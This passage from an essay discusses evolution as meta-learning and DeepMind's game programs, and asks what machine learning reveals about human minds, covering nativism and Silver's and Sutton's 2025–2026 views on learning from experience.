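A preprint by Grimmer turns the relation between evolution and learning into a model that either side could use. It treats evolution as *meta-learning*, a slow outer process that selects the starting point for a fast inner one. The model uses the objective of an existing method, MAML++, which scores a starting point by the learner's errors throughout its training instead of only at the end:

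score = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ

Here L₁ is the error after the first round of learning, L₂ the error after the second, and so on. The weights w set how much each round counts, and a lower score is better. Suppose one newborn's errors over three rounds are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1, and another's are 0.4, 0.3 and 0.2. The first ends up more skilled, but if all three rounds count equally, its average error is 0.5 and the other's is 0.3, so selection favours the second.

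Grimmer interprets the early rounds as childhood. Animals that learn too slowly die young, which creates pressure towards fast learning. The outer process determines how much is innate, so nobody has to decide this in advance. The amount would differ between the ibex and the Go program, because early mistakes kill an ibex but do almost no harm to a Go program.

Designers also work by trial and error. Alan Turing compared this process to evolution in 1950, in a passage that Long quotes. He imagined building a machine like a child's mind, teaching it, and then trying another. The machine's structure corresponds to heredity, changes to it to mutations, and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. Turing expected this process to be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can often think of a change that will fix it.

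DeepMind's work fits the description closely. The company built AlphaGo, found what the program could do without, and built AlphaGo Zero. It chose AlphaStar's network by testing which components learned best from human games. It is more useful to say who learned what, and when, than to call all of this learning. DeepMind's staff learned over several years that residual networks suit Go, and AlphaGo Zero had such a network before its first game. If all of this counted as learning, every part of every program would be learned, and it would be meaningless to compare what is built into DQN and AlphaGo.

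### From machines to human minds

King argues that how a machine learns is relevant to human minds only if people learn the same way, and he doubts that they do. He cites figures that a child hears about 10 million words or word fragments a year, while a large language model trains on around 300 billion, which would take a child 30,000 years to hear. Childers and colleagues make a similar point about Go, and estimate the winning program's training at about 200,000 human years. This looks too high, since the 30 million self-play games behind AlphaGo's value network would take about 82,000 years at one game a day, though that is still far longer than a human life.

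Rothschild is more hopeful, arguing that if AI systems turn out to be good models of human learning, human learning is probably associationist at its core. Whether they are is a question for psychology and neuroscience. In a September 2025 podcast interview that Rothschild quotes, Sutton said that "supervised learning is not something that happens in nature" and that squirrels do not go to school. Rothschild agrees that nature provides no labelled examples, but suggests that brains may construct their own. Dopamine signals in mammals follow the difference between expected and actual reward, much as temporal difference learning does in DQN.

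AlphaGo is also weak evidence for nativism about language. Marcus wrote that AlphaGo and its successors gave new evidence for the nativist view that children need innate machinery for handling trees to learn language. But the tree in a Go program records moves and possible replies, whereas a tree in linguistics records how the words of a sentence group together. Both have branches, but that is a weak link between them. Language models have since become fluent without built-in syntactic trees, although, as King would point out, they were trained on far more words than any child hears.

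A machine can still disprove a claim that something is impossible, as AlphaGo Zero did by mastering Go without human teaching. It provides little evidence about how people master Go, since nobody has played millions of games. A program's success can reveal more about the task than about minds. Long recalls that Douglas Hofstadter predicted in 1979 that any program able to beat everyone at chess would have general intelligence. By 1996, after seeing what chess programs could do, Hofstadter said he used to think chess required thought.

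### Silver, Sutton and Marcus on what comes next

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, David Silver, who led the AlphaGo work, and Sutton (2025) describe the recent past as an era of human data, in which language models became very general by training on what people had written. They predict that a new generation of agents will reach superhuman ability by "learning predominantly from experience", meaning the agents' own experience.

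The word "predominantly" makes this weaker than any of the four claims. An agent could start from human text and have much built in, as long as most of its learning came later. AlphaStar might qualify, since it trained for 44 days after imitating people. But the essay's forecast is about AI in general, which makes it far more ambitious than anything in the AlphaGo Zero paper. Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), which introduces a talk by Sutton, describes the change as moving beyond learning *solely* from human data.

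Sutton has since taken a stronger position. Constantin (2026) reports in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab* that he left Keen, the company of the games programmer John Carmack, in July 2026 to build an AI that learns in real time on about 20 watts. According to Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, his new company, Oak Lab, wants agents to learn continuously from their own experience "rather than from us". Sutton estimates that language models account for roughly a quarter of intelligence. He and Javed, his co-founder and former student, call synthetic data "a big mistake".

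Their reason is what they call the big world hypothesis, which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge will always be approximate and need constant updating. DeepMind's game programs avoided this problem because each trained on software that reproduced its game exactly, and could stop learning once it was good enough. If Sutton and Javed are right, the conditions that let AlphaZero do without human knowledge do not exist outside games, and a different kind of learner is necessary.

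Silver has stayed closer to the earlier methods. His company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence with the methods behind DeepMind's game-playing systems, and was valued at $5 billion by September 2026, according to Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"*. Junhyuk Oh, first author on DeepMind's paper on discovered learning rules, is one of the new co-founders. Adshead (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence strikes Google Cloud deal for Vera Rubin GPU power*, calls the company "anti-LLM" and says it is building reinforcement-learning "superlearners". Stanciuc (2026), in *AlphaGo's David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*, describes the goal as a self-learning AI. These descriptions suggest the fourth claim, that people supply no human data, but leave open how much structure the designers will build in.

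In 2018 Marcus called programs of the AlphaGo type "a deeply structured hybrid", because they combined neural networks with tree search, a technique from older, hand-written symbolic AI. Buckner reported in 2023 that Marcus still recommended hybrids, in which programmers add symbolic rules and knowledge based on theories of child development. The symbolic part of the programs Marcus had praised was a search procedure and the rules of a game, with nothing drawn from such theories.

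AlphaZero can be called both "hybrid" and "learning from experience", because the first term refers to a system's components and the second to the source of its skill. People wrote AlphaZero's search, and it learned how to play from its own games.
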